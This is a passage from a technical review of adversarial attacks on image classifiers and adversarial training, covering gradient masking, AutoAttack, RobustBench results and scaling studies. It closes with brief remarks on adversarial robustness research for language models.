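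Sharma and Chen argued that their examples had minimal visual distortion, but their results only partly support this. The images they showed came from a gentler setting, at which just 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. Their attack shows how little the 0.3 limit covers, but it did not break the defense in the strict sense, because the most strongly changed pixel typically moved by almost the full range from black to white. Carlini and colleagues cite the paper as useful research that goes outside a defense's threat model, and say that such results are not a break.

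In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made the broader claim that their MNIST network kept "significant resistance" to changes with a limited ℓ2 norm, with quite good accuracy even at a norm of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse people. They had tested this only with PGD, and later corrected the claim.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the released network with attacks that use no gradients, including the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the edge of the misclassified region towards the original. At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, enough to change 25 pixels by 0.3 each, a gradient attack similar to PGD left 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left 37% and all the attacks together left 35%. The median ℓ2 change needed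 to fool the network was 1.4, whereas the 2017 paper had suggested more than 5. An ordinary network needed 1.1, so adversarial training had added very little ℓ2 robustness.

PGD adversarial training made the network easier to fool when the attacker could change only a few pixels but by any amount. Schott and colleagues needed to change a median of four pixels to fool the adversarially trained network and nine to fool the ordinary one. With twelve pixels, they fooled the adversarially trained network on every image.

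Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained why PGD had missed this. They retrained the MNIST network and compared gradient attacks with gradient-free ones on 1,000 test images:

| Allowed change | Accuracy under PGD or a variant of it | Accuracy under a gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| ℓ2 up to 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% |
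| ℓ1 up to 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% |

The cause is the network's threshold filters, which turn on only when a pixel's value passes about 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker can't push a black pixel that far, so the filters stay off and the remaining loss is smooth enough for PGD. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, which would change the prediction. But the gradient through a filter that is off is zero, so PGD can't use it to choose those pixels, while a gradient-free attack doesn't need the gradient.

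The MNIST network masks its gradients, but mainly against attacks it wasn't trained on. Within the ℓ∞ range, the gradient-free attack did much worse than PGD, as expected when a network's gradients are useful. Tramèr and Boneh saw no comparable masking on CIFAR-10, where their gradient attacks were also stronger than the gradient-free one under the ℓ1 norm. Their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was weak against ℓ1 attacks, with 16.4% accuracy. Schott and colleagues had described the MNIST defense as overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh considered this somewhat unfair, because the network did what it was trained to do.

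### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the obvious remedy, training on several kinds of adversarial examples at once, cannot always work. They used an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input has one strong feature that usually matches the class and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features slightly so that they indicate the wrong class, while an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole allowed perturbation to reverse the strong feature.

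When the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input from class +1, its strong feature still points to +1, but its weak features now point to −1. An input from class −1 altered by the ℓ1 attacker has the same pattern. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any accuracy it gains against one attack is lost against the other, and its average accuracy over both can't exceed 50%. Tramèr and Boneh did not claim that the proof carries over to real images, which are much less tidy.

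In their experiments the conflict was real but milder. They trained on whichever type of attack raised the loss most for each image, and then let the attacker choose the worst type:

- On MNIST, with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the jointly trained network kept 52.4% accuracy. Without any conflict, 71.8% would have been possible, judging by networks trained on one type each. The joint network had also learned threshold filters, so PGD-style training had itself produced gradient masking.
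- On CIFAR-10, with ℓ1 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks at half the usual ε, joint training reached 61.1%, out of a possible 66.2%.
- Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, combined with the same ℓ∞ attacks, reduced an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 8.7%. Joint training raised this to 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could blend a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes.

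Joint training therefore helps a good deal, but only against the types of change included in training, and each added type makes training more demanding. A review of defenses in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice but unable to transfer from one threat model to another.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Athalye and colleagues also had a reservation about scale, citing 2016 work in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its images are far larger than CIFAR-10's, and PGD training multiplies the computation needed for every update.

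Researchers have since made adversarial training work on ImageNet, at least for smaller changes to the image. The usual ImageNet limit is ε = 4, half the value for CIFAR-10. *EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a software toolkit and trained networks, reports results at this limit under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The weakest network in its comparison, an old design named VGG13, classified 49.14% of clean images correctly and 23.08% under attack. Newer designs did better, and a small vision transformer beat ResNet-50, a common convolutional network of similar size, by 4.3 percentage points under attack and 1.3 points on clean images.

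Robust ImageNet networks are now common enough for researchers in other fields to use them ready-made. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a comparison with human perception, used four adversarially trained networks to generate images and tested 17 more from a public collection. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists poor scaling with model size and a persistent loss of accuracy on clean images among the main weaknesses of adversarial training.

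## AutoAttack, RobustBench and the defense as a baseline

Athalye and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defense they tested, which takes an expert's time for every new paper. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run without tuning. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

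### Why plain PGD can miss adversarial examples

Most papers at the time tested their defenses only with PGD or a weaker attack. PGD's success depends heavily on its step size, which stays fixed throughout a run. Large steps explore the allowed range but overshoot narrow peaks in the loss, while small steps can climb a peak but explore little. When Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, the loss usually levelled off early, so running many steps does not make a PGD test strong.

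The usual loss can also fail. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, turns the class scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image is:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is close to 0. With two classes and scores of 200 and 0, the wrong class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 raises that probability to 12% without changing the prediction.

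A network can therefore look robust just because its scores are large. Croce and Hein found this in a 2019 CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same PGD attack much more effective.

### The four attacks

Croce and Hein addressed the step-size problem with Auto-PGD (APGD). It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

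They also introduced a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale of the scores cancels out. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −0.5, and so do scores of 1,000, 700 and 400.

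AutoAttack combines these ideas with two existing attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, in one run of 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. This resembles MultiTargeted.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

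*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the last of these, uses random search. The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that raise or lower pixel values by ε. It then picks a random square, pushes the pixels inside it to one end of their allowed range, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Against an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed scattered pixels instead of squares.

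Square Attack is useful when gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network trained with a defense called clean logit pairing, PGD reduced accuracy to 62.4% in a single run and to 4.1% with 10,000 restarts. Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% in a single run.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Adding an attack can therefore lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, and if one attack fails badly, the others can still find adversarial examples.

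### Results on 49 networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, meaning networks with no random component. They measured lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed from its published accuracy by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had already used 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

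The table compares PGD training with four other CIFAR-10 defenses. Two of them, feature scattering and k-winners-take-all, had already done badly under stronger attacks. The other two are bilateral adversarial training, a faster relative of PGD training, and hidden-space restriction, which separates the classes in the network's internal layers.

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
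|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
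| Hidden-space restriction | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |

Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained networks' accuracy was 3.0 percentage points below the published figure on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 below on MNIST. Bilateral adversarial training fell 40 points short of its published figure. An attack using only the cross-entropy loss would have missed this drop, because it left accuracy above the published figure. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack exposed most of the weakness. Seven CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8 had published accuracies above the PGD-trained network's 47.04% but were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

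The appendix describes the two PGD-trained networks only as publicly available, but they are almost certainly the ones from the attack contests, because the published figures match the lab's own entries exactly. The 47.04% comes from a single 20-step PGD run in *CIFAR10 challenge*, and the 89.62% comes from PGD with 50 restarts in *MNIST challenge* (2017). The 2017 paper gives slightly different figures for its own networks.

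If AutoAttack and the contest tested the same CIFAR-10 network, the three-point drop in accuracy was not new, because contestants had already reduced accuracy to 43.99%. AutoAttack came within five images of that result using 19 gradient runs of 100 steps each, plus Square Attack, without any tuning to this network. On MNIST, AutoAttack was weaker than the best contest entry, leaving 50 more images correctly classified.

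### The odd result on MNIST

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack did much worse than the gradient attacks, as expected of an attack that doesn't use the model's weights. On MNIST, it did better than both versions of APGD, reducing accuracy to 88.56% compared with their 90.57%. A black-box attack beating white-box attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking.

The gap is small, though, and mostly reflects how little computation the gradient attacks used. APGD with cross-entropy ran only once. With five restarts, it lowered accuracy to 89.40%. In the contest, PGD with Output Diversified Initialization lowered accuracy to 88.13%, slightly below the 88.25% that Andriushchenko and colleagues reached using Square Attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each.

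Square Attack was also the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. One of these networks has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.97%, while the better version of APGD reduced it only to 94.88%, so Square Attack can beat APGD even on a network whose robustness is real.

Gradient masking on the PGD-trained MNIST network is far more severe under ℓ2 changes than under ℓ∞ changes. At an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the network kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts but only 2.4% against a single run of Square Attack. Within the ℓ∞ range, the network's gradients most likely make adversarial examples harder to find but do not hide many of them. This is an inference from the scores, and a new kind of attack could still prove it wrong.

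MNIST is also an unusually easy case for ℓ∞ defenses because nearly all its pixels are black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding every pixel to black or white made an ordinary network about as robust as PGD training did. CIFAR-10 has no such simple defense, so it is the more informative test.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. It invited new networks and used AutoAttack as the standard test, whereas the earlier contests had invited new attacks on a fixed network.

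An entry's network must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same image, and classify without first running an optimization loop. These conditions exclude the main sources of obfuscated gradients, and PGD-trained networks meet all three. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to share their weights so that the organizers can run the test themselves. The organizers acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a ranking open to every defense.

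AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these rules, so it gives a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The organizers added the warning after 30 restarts of Square Attack helped reduce the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defense from 18.50% to 7.40%. They also accept results from outside attacks, and a "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy from any of them.

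That column can change the ranking. On the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, a network with an added component called MeanSparse had the highest score under AutoAttack, 75.28%. An attack that worked around the component lowered this to 73.10%, which put the network second. A defense based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used examples made on the network it was built from. The column is incomplete, though. It gives 44.04% for PGD training, although contestants had reached 43.99% on what is almost certainly the same network.

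PGD training, listed under its 2018 conference paper, ranked 79th of 99 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy. The top entry had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. An ordinary network, included for comparison, had 0% robust accuracy and 94.78% clean accuracy. No entry dates from after 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind recent work.

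One entry also has a proven lower bound of 32.24% on its robust accuracy, very close to its 32.64% under attack. But this guarantee comes with low accuracy on clean images, only 44.73%.

Croce and colleagues also found that, among the collected networks, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to do better on naturally shifted versions of the dataset, both with and without an attack. But ℓ∞-trained networks were worse than ordinary ones at recognizing images that belonged to none of their classes. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks.

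### How later networks gained almost 30 points

Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that the best RobustBench entries were still variants of PGD adversarial training. Researchers kept the basic loop of attacking each image and training on the result, and improved other parts of the method.

One improvement was to stop training earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that accuracy under attack on new images can fall late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists the 2018 recipe as 200 passes through the data with no early stopping.

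Another was TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It replaces the loss on the attacked image with two terms:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer on the clean image. In the second term, D measures how much an allowed change to the image alters the network's predicted probabilities, and β sets the term's weight. PGD again searches for the worst allowed change.

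Most of the remaining gains came from more training images and larger networks. In the table, "WRN" stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width.

| Training method | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2018) | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
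| Early stopping (2020) | WRN-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Unlabeled real images (2019) | WRN-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Better image generators (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Scaling study (2024) | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The rows differ in more than one way. For example, the early-stopping network is twice as wide as the 2018 one, and TRADES used a slightly smaller ε of about 7.9. Comparing entries with the same architecture is more useful. On WRN-34-10, the best entry without extra images reached 58.04% in 2022, so better training methods alone added 14 points, almost half of the total gain.

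The quality of synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. On WRN-28-10, one group reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million images in 2021, and another reached 67.31% in 2023 with 20 million from a better generator. Making the network larger brings diminishing gains. With the same million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% on WRN-28-10 to 64.20% on WRN-70-16, but only to 64.58% on the even larger WRN-106-16.

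The top entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), which studied how robustness grows with network size, data and computation. It predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that scaling alone could not practically take it far beyond the paper's own result. In a small test, people also scored no higher than about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. If that result holds up, the realistic target at ε = 8 is about 90% rather than 100%, and the best network is still about 16 points below it.

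### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Recent assessments treat adversarial training as one of the field's few sound defenses, but not a solution. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it well motivated because it assumes a clear limit on what the attacker may do and researchers can test it with strong white-box attacks. They still consider robustness to small ℓp changes a largely unsolved "toy" problem. The RobustBench scores support both judgments, since the best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images when pixels may change by about 3% of their range.

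They worry mainly that research on language models lacks the conditions that made even this progress measurable. Text has no agreed equivalent of ε, and a successful attack is harder to define. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits adaptive attacks with breaking more than 50 published defenses, and shared leaderboards with making later results comparable. It warns that fewer outsiders will retest defenses for language models because attacking these models costs so much more.

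*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often compare attacks in flawed ways and presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations. Croce and colleagues had already warned that new attacks might be overfitted to the PGD-trained and TRADES networks, because nearly everyone tested attacks on those two.

AutoAttack automated a fixed set of attacks, but designing an adaptive attack still required an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this. Their agent broke 75% of defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. AI agents have become far better at long programming tasks since early 2025, so these results probably understate what current models could do.
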